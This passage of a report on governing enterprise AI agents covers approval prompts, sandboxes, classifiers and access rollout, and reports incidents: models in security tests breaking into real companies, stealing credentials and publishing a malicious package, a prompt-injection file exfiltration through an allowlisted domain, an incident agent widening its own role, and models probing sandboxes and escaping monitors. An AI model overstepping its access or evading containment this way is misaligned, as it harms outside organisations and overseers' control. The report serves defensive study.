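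Anthropic's internal figures support earned trust a little more. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and the users worked for the company that makes it.

This evidence doesn't distinguish between the three explanations, and all three probably contribute. An administrator who notices that experienced staff approve everything automatically shouldn't take that as a reason to give the agent wider access.

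Claude Code also stops to ask questions without being required to, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. About a third of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and only 11% were to get approval before acting. An organisation that removes every approval prompt will therefore still have agents waiting for answers, which can stall scheduled work that runs when nobody is there.

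### Sandboxes and the number of prompts

A sandbox reduces permission prompts by making more actions safe enough to run without approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use of Claude Code. The agent could change files only in its working folder and connect only to approved servers, and it asked for permission to go beyond those limits. Anthropic doesn't give the number of users or the period covered, so the 84% is best taken as one company's experience.

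Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, reports a smaller effect, with sandboxed agents stopping 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two companies may be counting different things. An agent can stop for reasons unrelated to permission, such as to ask a question about the task, and a sandbox doesn't prevent those stops.

In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use of Codex with a sandbox and a reviewing agent, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone in manual mode. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. By these numbers, the sandbox prevented about 93% of the possible interruptions and the reviewer prevented nearly all of the rest. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the ratios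 depend on the work and on how the sandbox is set up. They also found cases in which attackers could mislead the reviewer, and they don't regard the reviewer as a guarantee.

A sandbox would help Cowork less where the work runs through connectors, because it contains code and files but not messages sent through a mail connector. A sales team whose agent mostly reads customer records and drafts email would gain little from a better sandbox, and would have to block tools or rely on the classifier.

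### The decisions in 300 tool calls

We can estimate how much work an approval rule creates for people by making a few assumptions. Suppose an employee's agent makes 300 tool calls a day, of which 210 only read and 90 change something. Once every ten days, one of the changes is an overreaching action. Suppose also that a person takes ten seconds to make each decision, that the classifier has the error rates in Anthropic's first account, and that everything it blocks goes to a person. A company with 100 such employees would have ten overreaching actions a day.

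| What reaches a person | Decisions per employee per day | Time per employee | Decisions per day, 100 employees | Overreaching actions among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every call | 300 | 50 minutes | 30,000 | 10 |
| Changes only | 90 | 15 minutes | 9,000 | 10 |
| Classifier blocks only | 1.3 | 13 seconds | about 130 | about 8 |

Besides taking time, frequent approval prompts make it hard to do anything else between them. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Over a five-day week that is four hours a day, so a person who had to approve every call would face a prompt every 48 seconds. If only changes needed approval, there would still be one every two minutes and 40 seconds.

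The rules also differ in how often a prompt involves real overreach. A person who approves every call meets one overreaching action in 3,000 prompts. The rate is one in 900 when only changes need approval, and about one in 15 with classifier blocks. Under all three rules, a real case reaches each employee about once every ten to twelve days. But someone who finds one in every 15 prompts is probably more likely to keep reading them than someone who sees hundreds or thousands of harmless prompts for each real case, though Anthropic's figures don't measure the size of this effect. About 120 of the 130 blocks would still be false alarms. Even if overreach were ten times rarer, people would still face about 121 decisions a day, because the number of false alarms hardly depends on how common overreach is.

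Under the third rule, the classifier lets through one or two overreaching actions a day, and no person sees them. Under the first two rules, people see all ten overreaching actions but prevent only the ones they notice, which would be one or two at the testers' rate of 13.6%. They would have to catch more than 83% to do better than the classifier. A careful reviewer with a handful of prompts might manage that, but one with 300 a day probably wouldn't.

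Sending every block to a person is also more demanding than what the products do. When blocked, Claude Code's agent first looks for another way to do the job, and a person gets involved after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At the rate in OpenAI's snapshot, an employee with 300 calls a day would answer about one request every 11 days.

A company could instead ask for approval only when an action can't be undone. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls made through its developer platform were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At 300 calls a day, that would mean two or three decisions, almost as few as the classifier produces, and a person would review the actions where mistakes do the most harm. However, nearly half of the traffic behind that estimate was software engineering. An agent that answers customers all day would take far more irreversible actions,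 so the rule would spare people far fewer approvals.

The assumptions overstate how much overreach the second rule would catch, because they treat all overreach as a change. A company that reviewed only changes would miss an agent searching configuration files for other people's passwords, since the agent is only reading. For Cowork, the second rule would create fewer prompts than the table shows, because Cowork users approve a write tool once per task instead of once per call.

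### How closely organisations supervise agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the most comprehensive survey of agents in working use. The researchers interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. Their main results cover the 86 responses about agents in production or in a pilot. Most of the researchers are from American universities, and others are from IBM and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Accenture, Amazon, Google, IBM, SAP and several other technology companies supported the work with gifts.

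Sixty respondents answered a question about how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes. Of these, 68% reported ten or fewer and 47% reported fewer than five. (The 68% figure is for "at most 10" steps in the abstract and fewer than ten in the body of the paper.) The researchers recruited through a Berkeley conference, an online course, a practitioners' meetup and social media, so the sample wasn't random. They describe the results as evidence of how teams work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Even in a random sample of 60, the 68% could be off by about 12 points in either direction.

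A step isn't a fixed amount of work or risk either, since five database searches count the same as five payments. The figure still shows that most of these teams built agents that return to a person quickly, and the interviews suggest this was deliberate. In 16 of the 20 cases, the developers set the sequence of tasks in advance. Some agents had read-only access, such as one that writes reports on technical faults for engineers. Others had the same access rights as the employee using them, or had to pass automatic checks before their changes took effect. One team let its agent explore freely, but only in a sandbox.

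These results mostly fit the Controlled posture, with developers writing the limits into the agent. But the survey can't show how many organisations restrict agents, supervise them or leave them alone. Respondents were people who build agents, answering about systems already in use, so an organisation in Lockdown had nothing to report. Employees who connect their own tools to an office agent, under something like Open, were unlikely to receive the survey because they aren't developers.

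The same teams were cautious, but interviewees put quality and correctness ahead of security, which they treated largely as a by-product of design choices such as read-only access. In the survey, 69% of respondents reported that their agents retrieve confidential data. Read-only access doesn't by itself prevent leaks, so a limit chosen for reliability may leave the more serious risk in place.

Anthropic's platform data cover far more activity in much less detail. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval step, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Claude classified each call from its context. Anthropic checked the classifications by hand and found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower than 73%.

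These are shares of calls rather than organisations, so one company whose agent makes a million calls a month counts as much as a thousand companies that make a thousand each. An agent may also have a later reviewer whom Anthropic can't see.

People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. The tasks where an agent has the most room to go wrong are therefore the ones people check least. This is an argument for setting limits on a complex task before it starts instead of relying on someone to review it along the way.

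Most people don't leave agents alone for long. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. A company that wants to know how much unsupervised work its agents do should look at these long turns, since an average would hide them.

### Bans and unsanctioned use

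Clinton's warning about shadow adoption contains two claims, that employees use agents their employer hasn't approved and that refusing approval makes them do it. People often offer evidence for the first claim as evidence for the second.

An anonymous survey at a 1,000-person company in Lockdown might find that 200 employees use a personal agent for work, but this wouldn't show how many do so because of the ban. Perhaps 150 of them would still use one if the company offered Cowork, because they prefer another product or already pay for their own account. The ban would then be responsible for 50 cases, whereas it would be responsible for all 200 if everyone would have switched to Cowork. It's also possible that the company adopted Lockdown because it had discovered employees using personal accounts, in which case the unsanctioned use led to the ban.

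A survey question about ever having used an unapproved AI tool counts both a person who once asked a chatbot to rephrase a sentence and a person whose agent reads the company mailbox every morning, although only the second has given an agent access to tools. Where an employer has no policy, respondents also have to guess what "unapproved" means.

Neither Anthropic's usage data nor the survey by Pan and colleagues can show how common unsanctioned use is. Anthropic counted sessions and tool calls whether or not an employer had approved them, and Pan and colleagues asked about deployed systems that someone was willing to describe to researchers.

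The closest evidence is about how people treat controls inside tools they are allowed to use. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. About 5% had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed a whole programming language, which in practice permits nearly anything. Anthropic also found that 62% had at some point switched off the permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". Gusto, a payroll software company, told Anthropic that it adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

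Many people will therefore get rid of a control that interrupts them often enough, even at an AI company where staff know the risks. This makes Clinton's second claim more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because the behaviour is different in kind. Writing a broad rule takes a few seconds, and the product offers the option. Using a personal account with company data breaks a policy and may get someone fired, so presumably fewer people will do it. An administrator can also usually find and override a setting in a company product, while work in a personal account leaves no record that the company can read.

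Some people comply with a ban. Pan and colleagues interviewed several teams whose companies prohibited certain outside software libraries, and the teams built their own versions that met the rules. These engineers had the time and skill to build a substitute, and a team that had ignored the policy would have been unlikely to tell the interviewers. Most office workers can't build their own agent. They can do without one, ask for access or use a personal account, and their choice probably depends on how much they need an agent and whether anyone answers their request.

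A company can test the claim on itself when it leaves Lockdown. It can give Cowork to some departments a few months before the others, choosing them at random or at least without regard to how hard they pushed for access, and compare traffic from personal Claude accounts in the two groups over that period. A clear fall in the departments with access, and none in those still waiting, would be good evidence that the ban had been driving personal use. The comparison would miss use on phones connected to mobile networks, and it would miss other suppliers' products unless the security team counted that traffic too. Personal accounts would also have to stay unblocked in both groups, which some companies will find too risky.

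The size of the effect is a guess until more organisations publish comparisons of this kind. A security team in Lockdown should assume that some employees use personal agents, because watching for them takes little effort. An approved agent would do useful work at a risk the company can limit, which is a much better reason to move to Controlled than the supposed greater danger of staying in Lockdown.

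## Incidents in which access limits failed or were missing

A company can limit an agent's risk only if its access limits work the way the administrator thinks they do. A limit is configured when someone has written it in a settings page, a policy or an instruction to the model, and enforced when it stops the agent from taking the action. Usually a limit is both, but the settings page looks the same when a configured limit isn't enforced. Several incidents from 2025 and 2026 began with people relying on a limit that was configured but not enforced, or that covered less than they assumed.

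### Test machines with a live internet connection

The most serious of these incidents happened in security tests rather than in ordinary business deployments. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained access to the real systems of three outside organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the tester asks a model to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

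The models could run commands on test machines belonging to Irregular, a firm that runs evaluations for Anthropic. The models had their usual safety training but not the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its released products. Anthropic told them in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Both companies believed this, but they had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The machines were online, and the only limit on internet access was the statement in the prompt.

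In the first incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

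PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package automatically, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed any of the three incidents at the time. The earliest took place in April. Anthropic found them only on 23 and 24 July, up to about three months later, when it searched the transcripts of 141,006 test runs after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of its disclosure hadn't noticed the intrusions either. These delays are a warning for anyone considering the Open posture, which depends on somebody reading the records soon after the event.

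Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It has since promised continuous monitoring of test transcripts, better tools for investigating them and closer checks on the firms it works with. It says checking every route to the internet before the tests began would also have helped. A company can do a simple version of this check by trying to open an outside website from the agent's environment before the agent starts work.

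Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models did what the exercise asked while believing that nothing was real. This explanation fits the third incident best, since the research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. It fits the first less well, because Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the system was real and carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was not. Anthropic says that Mythos 5's behaviour fell short.

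Both explanations can be true, and an administrator doesn't need to choose between them, because a working network block would have prevented all three incidents whatever the models believed. Anthropic also says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour, but this is a prediction, since the tests didn't include those safeguards.

In OpenAI's incident, by contrast, the environment was isolated, but OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. Such a flaw is harder for a company to test for than a connection that somebody forgot to close.

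### An approved domain and the wrong account

Cowork's egress allowlist, the list of addresses its agent could send traffic to, had to include Anthropic's API address because the product can't run without it. The agent could also read the files in the folder its user had connected. People assumed the allowlist meant that data could go only to trusted places.

Anthropic learned from an outside party that hidden instructions in a malicious file could lead the agent to upload other files from the folder to an attacker's account on Anthropic's file-storage service. The sandbox and the proxy's list of allowed destinations both worked as designed, but the proxy let the files through because the service was on the list.

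Anthropic doesn't say who reported the problem. In *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Willison (2026) credited PromptArmor with demonstrating the same outcome in a post dated 14 January.

Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as granting a capability than as approving a destination. The entry gives access to every function reachable through the domain, according to InfoQ's (2026) summary of the case. Anthropic fixed this by checking the account as well as the address. A new proxy inside the virtual machine passes a request to Anthropic only if it carries that session's token. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because, at the server, a request from Cowork looks like any other customer's.

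The case also limits Clinton's argument for egress allowlists, which holds only if the attacker can't open an account on any approved site. Many business services, including file storage and online forms, let anyone open one. An administrator reviewing the list should therefore check what an outsider with an account could receive through each site. This includes public package registries, which Harmonic Security allows under Controlled, because they also accept uploads.

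Logs would have been little help afterwards. Anthropic points out that when hidden instructions steer an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. An alert for unapproved destinations would not have fired, because this destination was approved.

Anthropic says that the part that failed in this incident was the allowlist proxy its own engineers had written, and that the standard components that isolate its products have been dependable.

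### When nobody answers the prompt

A fault in Cowork could count an unanswered prompt as approved once a cloud session's environment had disconnected. The limit that failed was the approval requirement, rather than a restriction on access. The agent could use whatever files and connectors the user had given it, but the user expected it to wait for approval before taking certain actions. Harmonic Security says that the fault, fixed on 13 August 2026, affected requests to approve a whole plan as well as individual permissions, and that companies still running older versions remain exposed.

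This is the least documented of the incidents. The only source is a short warning in Harmonic Security's guide, and several of the guide's other claims about Cowork have had to be corrected. The warning doesn't say who found the fault, how long it had existed or whether any harmful action went through because of it. A company that used cloud sessions before the fix could search its telemetry for approvals recorded while the user was away, although the fault may have made these look like ordinary ones.

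If the account is right, the fault made manual approval unreliable when people most need it, which is when they are away from their desks. It would also have been hard to find by testing, because a tester who answers every prompt never triggers it. A better test would be to leave some prompts unanswered, close the laptop and check afterwards what the agent did.

Claude Code had a milder version of the problem by design. If a user didn't answer the agent's question within 60 seconds, the agent was set to proceed on its best judgement, according to NoCode.tech, a site about software tools. A countdown appeared only in the last 20 seconds. The timeout didn't apply to permission requests, so actions that needed approval still required it, but a question about which approach to take could be the user's only chance to prevent a mistake. Anthropic has since turned the timeout off by default, though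 users can turn it back on.

Approval can also come too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, opening a project could run commands from its settings file before Claude Code asked the user whether to trust the folder. Claude Code now waits for the answer before reading those settings.

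### Settings that the software ignored

Ordinary bugs can also leave a configured limit unenforced. Anthropic's *Desktop changelog* (2026) records a fix in May for administrators' rules on individual tools, which the app had not been enforcing in some types of session. Anthropic's release notes for Cowork's desktop app (2026) list two more fixes in June, both for customers who run the model through their own provider. On 5 June the company fixed connectors that requested broader permissions than the administrator had configured. On 16 June it fixed a bug that made the app ignore the catch-all entry in a tool policy, which covers every tool the policy doesn't name.

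The catch-all fault is worrying because a careful administrator would rely on that entry most. Suppose a company allowed three tools by name and used the catch-all to block the rest. Its policy would have looked like a strict allowlist, but the block would have had no effect. The notes don't record how long the fault lasted or whether it led to any harm.

Sometimes a setting works as documented, but the administrator misunderstands what it does. Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for the Slack chat service, has a setting that restricts it to certain roles. Harmonic Security explains that every built-in role already includes access, so turning on the restriction blocks nobody until the company moves people to custom roles. Similarly, if a company deploys an empty list of MCP servers to block them all, any servers named in a second setting will still load.

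Users' own rules can also bypass an active check. When a user enters auto mode in Claude Code, the software drops any of their rules known to allow arbitrary code, such as one permitting every shell command. Anthropic says the commands most able to do damage would otherwise bypass the classifier, and that its list of rules to drop will always be incomplete.

When software can't read its access settings, blocking access is safer than ignoring them. Harmonic Security reports that since late August 2026 the desktop app has blocked MCP servers and extensions when it can't read the organisation's settings for them. Previously, it ignored the unreadable values. An unreadable settings file for Claude Code now prevents sessions from starting. An administrator's typo can therefore stop a whole department's work, but somebody will report it within minutes.

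A company can check for all of these faults by attempting the forbidden action and seeing whether it fails. Harmonic Security recommends this for tenant restrictions, where an administrator can send a test request from the company network to confirm that the proxy adds its header. The same test works for a blocked mail tool or an unapproved website. The May fault affected only some types of session, so a company has to test local and cloud sessions separately, and it should repeat the tests after updates. Testing ten limits in both types of session takes 20 attempts, which one person could probably finish in a morning or automate.

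### Credentials within the agent's reach

In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tested an attack that deceives the user instead of the agent. The researcher sent an employee an email that looked like a normal request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt contained routine set-up steps and an instruction to send the cloud credentials stored on the employee's computer to an outside address. Anthropic reports that Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts with that prompt.

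This controlled exercise damaged no production system, but it shows how exposed the credentials were and why the model's own defences were the wrong limit to rely on. Those defences compare what the agent does with what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic says that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. That is debatable, since many contractors would ask why a password file had to leave the company. Regardless of that comparison, Anthropic recommends keeping credential files out of the agent's reach and blocking outgoing traffic to unapproved addresses, whatever the user appears to want.

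After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt in the company's chat system to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read those messages, so staff added a distinctive marker to the thread to help them notice if an agent picked the prompt up.

Stored credentials did lead to real damage in the PyPI incident. One of the 15 systems that ran the package belonged to a security company, whose scanner automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. Anthropic's model obtained credentials from the scanner's environment and used them to get further into the company's infrastructure. The credentials belonged to the victim's scanner, not to the agent, but the scanner had the same weakness as a badly configured agent because it processed material from strangers, without supervision, in an environment that held useful credentials.

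Clinton's rule is that an agent's environment should never hold a credential worth stealing. He gives this rule as one of the main reasons Anthropic can let an internal agent write more than half of the code its staff submit for review. That agent works in temporary virtual machines with no access to production keys, and a person reviews the code before it goes live. Cowork also keeps its agent away from common credential files such as cloud keys, according to Harmonic Security. But since 4 September 2026, users have been able to connect their home folder or a whole drive. A spreadsheet in which someone saved a password wouldn't be on any list of protected files, so administrators who allow access to local files should also limit which folders people can connect.

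### What case reports can establish

A single well-documented case is enough to show that a failure is possible. The file-upload case, for example, shows that an egress allowlist alone cannot be relied on to keep data inside a company. A first-hand account can also explain the cause in enough detail for other organisations to check whether they have the same weakness. The check usually takes little enough effort to be worth doing even if the failure is rare.

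Case reports can't show how often a failure happens, because they seldom give the number of times the limit held. Anthropic's review is a partial exception, with six affected runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That rate is a poor guide to office work, because the models had been told to break into something and ran without their usual safeguards. It also isn't the chance of an intrusion when isolation is missing, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the runs took place on machines that were online.

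These incidents also cannot show which posture is safer on average. Suppose reports describe three incidents at companies using Open and one at a company using Controlled. If the Open companies ran 300,000 tasks and the Controlled company ran 20,000, the rates are one and five incidents per 100,000 tasks, and Controlled looks worse. But with so few incidents, the difference could be due to chance. It could also be due to differences in the work the companies gave their agents. Nobody has published incident and task counts for the three postures.

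Public cases are not a fair sample either. Somebody has to notice an incident before anyone can report it, so organisations with good monitoring may appear to have more of them. Lockdown could appear to have no incidents because they happen in personal accounts that the company can't see. Suppliers also choose which incidents to disclose, and tend to disclose them after fixing the fault. Nearly all of the incidents above involve Anthropic's products or tests, partly because Anthropic wrote about them, so the list is not evidence that other companies' agents are safer.

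PBS reported the July intrusions, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler analysed them for its clients, but both relied on Anthropic's disclosure, so the three accounts count as one source. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and that METR would have access to all the transcripts. Retellings can change details. Harmonic Security writes that the file-upload route "was exploited before being fixed", whereas Anthropic describes a disclosure by an outside party and names no customer who lost files.

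Lowenstein Sandler judged that the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, nine days apart, "do not establish an industry pattern" but show that the risk is no longer hypothetical. That seems a fair reading. The cases are good reasons for a company to test its access limits and keep credentials away from its agents under any posture, but they don't show whether it should choose Controlled or Open.

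## How access is widened and withdrawn as evidence accumulates

Few organisations will keep their first posture for long. Other departments may ask to join after a successful pilot, or the security team may remove a tool after an incident. Anthropic, OpenAI and Harmonic Security all publish advice on widening an agent's access, but their advice is much clearer about the order of the steps than about how much evidence each step needs.

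### Published rules for expansion

Clinton calls Anthropic's own practice "admin-paced rollout". Administrators enable an agent for a small group, watch the telemetry and then expand access. He doesn't say how big the group should be, how long to watch or what finding would stop the expansion.

Anthropic advises Cowork customers to turn the agent on for specific teams and adjust "as adoption grows". Adoption shows that people find the agent useful, but a popular agent can still send files to the wrong person. Cowork's telemetry also records whether each approval was manual or automatic, which is a better guide. If automatic approvals rise from a fifth of actions to four-fifths during a trial, the last weeks tested the agent with much less human review than the first.

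OpenAI recommends an "expansion gate", a set of checks to complete before giving an agent more access. The security team documents how the agent could fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions and which sensitive actions need approval. The team also confirms that someone has approved the extra authority and that monitoring and recovery plans still cover the agent. Before granting broad autonomy, it rehearses its response to a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data. OpenAI wants evidence that the limits work. A month of good behavior may not provide that evidence, because the agent may never have run into a limit.

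OpenAI also prefers time-limited grants to permanent ones. An invoice agent might get permission to pay a new supplier during the week of a trade fair, after which the permission expires automatically. The drawback is that renewals take work. Twenty grants that expire every 30 days need about 240 renewals a year, and staff may start approving them without checking them. Quarterly expiry would reduce the number to 80.

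A company can also introduce inference hooks gradually. Harmonic Security recommends starting in shadow mode, which records verdicts without enforcing them. If 1,000 employees each send 20 prompts a day and the server wrongly denies 0.5% of them, enforcement would block 100 harmless prompts a day. A few days in shadow mode would reveal the problem before anyone lost work. The company can then start enforcement at a low rollout percentage and exempt some roles.

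Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, come closer to a scheme for promoting agents. They propose five levels of autonomy for agents in small and medium-sized companies. At Level 1 the agent answers questions and drafts text, at Level 2 it prepares decisions, and at Level 3 it uses tools with a person's approval. At Level 4 it handles standard cases alone and escalates the rest. Level 5 is nearly full autonomy, which they don't recommend as a starting point.

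Koch and Wellbrock consider Level 4 suitable "after stable metrics and governance". They suggest measuring quality, cost per case and how often people override the agent, but the ladder doesn't define "stable". They also rule out starting with some kinds of work, including large autonomous payments and legal commitments, so a person would still handle the invoice agent's subscription renewal. They describe the framework as conceptual and say it still needs validation in practice.

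### How much a clean record proves

Clinton, OpenAI and Harmonic Security give no numerical thresholds either, so a company has to set its own. It can at least use basic statistics to work out which failure rates a clean record rules out. If each task fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*, the highest failure rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than one task in 1,000 fails therefore takes about 3,000 clean tasks. Ten people who each run five tasks a day would need 60 working days.

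That calculation counts only the failures somebody notices. If reviewers notice half of them, the company needs 6,000 tasks to support the same claim. The calculation also holds only if later work resembles the trial, which is doubtful if the pilot users are enthusiasts who understand the agent well.

It is harder to judge how an agent would use a tool it doesn't have. Three thousand clean summaries provide almost no evidence about whether it should send email. A company can get more relevant evidence by letting the agent write drafts and counting how often staff correct the recipient or remove something confidential before sending. This resembles shadow mode, since the agent makes the decision but a person carries it out. Drafts won't show whether the agent resists prompt injection if no attacks occur during the trial, and a few ordinary weeks may not include any, so the security team has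 to plant some.

### Anthropic's incident-response agent

An agent can also start doing more without anyone widening its access. Anthropic's emergency agent did this after its upgrade to Opus 4.5, when it asked another agent for a code fix. Clinton gives the only account of this case.

Anthropic built the agent to take over the chores that follow a 2 a.m. alert, such as opening a chat channel, bringing in the right people and keeping records. The logs it could read contained no personal information, according to Clinton, and it couldn't edit or delete anything, change permissions or contact an outside address.

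The agent had found the cause of the incident in a stack trace, the list of steps a program was executing when it failed. In its reasoning, which staff read later, the agent noted that it had done what it was asked and that no human had arrived yet. It then asked, "What if I fixed the problem?" It couldn't change code itself, so it turned to another agent, which took requests in Slack and could write code but had to submit it for a person's review.

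Clinton concludes that controls can work even when an agent behaves unpredictably, since the exchange happened in a visible channel and a person still had to review the code. That is true, but the review requirement was a limit on the second agent. If the second agent had been allowed to deploy its own changes, the first could have altered production without any change to the first agent's permissions. An agent that can post messages can therefore trigger any action that other agents will take in response, and a company that reviews each agent's tools separately would miss this.

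The agent's role grew first, and Anthropic accepted the change afterwards by making such requests routine. The outcome was good here, but a company shouldn't rely on accepting changes afterwards for agents that can do more damage.

OpenAI's experience supports Clinton's other conclusion, that limits should not rest on beliefs about what today's model can do. Its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached a sandbox's limits. OpenAI found that a newer model built for long tasks often kept trying, sometimes by looking for a way out. A company that had relied on models stopping would have lost that protection when it upgraded.

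The advice can't be followed literally, because every limit rests on some belief about what the model can do to get around it. A sandbox that holds one model may have a flaw that a more capable one can find. OpenAI says it adapts its safeguards to each model's capabilities, as well as to the environment and the level of risk. The two positions are compatible if developers tighten or retest limits when a model shows signs of becoming more capable, but don't leave a powerful tool within its reach just because it has never misused it.

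### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI paused its own staff's access to that long-running model after it failed, during limited internal use, in ways that the company's tests before deployment had not captured, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). OpenAI built new tests from the failures, worked on the model's behaviour over long tasks, and added monitoring that follows a whole task instead of single actions. It also gave users more visibility and control. It then restored limited access.

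Other organisations can copy much of this sequence after an incident. They can turn the failure into a test, change the set-up until it passes, and restore access for a small group first.

A larger reversal followed in the same month, after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters where they could execute code. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved and closed it to researchers.

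In August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful results, for the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the condition for starting that run, "more evidence of alignment", which doesn't specify how much evidence is needed.

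OpenAI's monitoring had also been incomplete. The company had concentrated on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and had not monitored every workload that used tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It has since extended the coverage. While it was deciding when to resume, the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets its safety thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

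In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. During this pause, it had teams of agents try to escape the research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI also said it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

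OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred. Three weeks later, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified this. As of 24 October, OpenAI was training again, relying partly on repairs that no outsider had confirmed. Anthropic had stopped its cyber evaluations in July after finding the intrusions described earlier.

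These were laboratories' decisions about training and testing, often with unreleased models, and they don't imply that a company using Cowork or Codex should switch it off. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept working on customer-facing products during the August pause. A customer can't retrain a model or inspect its internal activity, as a laboratory can, but can usually remove the tool that caused the trouble within minutes, without needing to know why the model misbehaved.

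Customers can also lose access to a model through someone else's decision. Harmonic Security recounts that on 12 June 2026 Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone after a US export-control order, and restored them on 1 July. A company that moves its agents to another model should test them again, for the same reason it would test an upgrade. Users may also miss a switch, because Cowork falls back to Opus 5 without telling them when a safety classifier stops Fable 5.

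### Access that widens by default

Suppliers often change their products, and some changes give agents more access unless an administrator objects. Harmonic Security records three important ones in Cowork during the summer of 2026.

| Date | Change | Where it needed no new decision | What it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July | Sessions run in the cloud by default | Team plans | Limits set on company computers |
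| 7 July | Microsoft 365 connector can send email, change calendars and edit files | Possibly where administrators had already given consent | The assumption that the connector only reads |
| 10 September | Chrome extension and built-in browser on by default | Enterprise plans that had not disabled them | The rule that the browser stays off |

The cloud change didn't apply to every customer. Anthropic keeps cloud sessions off by default on Enterprise plans, where an owner must turn them on and then give a group access to them.

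The Microsoft 365 case is less clear. The new tools require consent from a Microsoft administrator and a separate switch for the organisation, but Harmonic Security warns companies that consented when the connector was read-only to check what it now permits. OpenAI recommends keeping any newly exposed action blocked until the connector's owner has reviewed it, which would prevent the problem.

The browser change affected companies that had relied on the default. An administrator who saw in August that the browser was off and left the setting alone would have found it on in September, whereas explicitly disabling it would have kept it off. Every important switch is therefore worth setting explicitly, even when the default already suits the company.

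Access can also widen through a company's own administration. Permissions from Cowork's roles are combined, so an employee who moves from finance to marketing but stays in both groups has the permissions of both. If an administrator manually moves someone to a custom role, the next full synchronisation with the company's directory can return that person to the old role without recording the change in the audit log. When Anthropic added connector permissions to roles in May, it set existing roles to "Always allow" and new ones to require approval. Roles created before then are worth checking, although the organisation's own rules still override both settings.

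Some defaults have become stricter. Since July, desktop extensions load only if an administrator enables them, and in August Anthropic removed the option to allow all browser actions at once. A company that never looks at its settings can therefore lose useful features as well as gain risky ones.

### Events that should trigger a review

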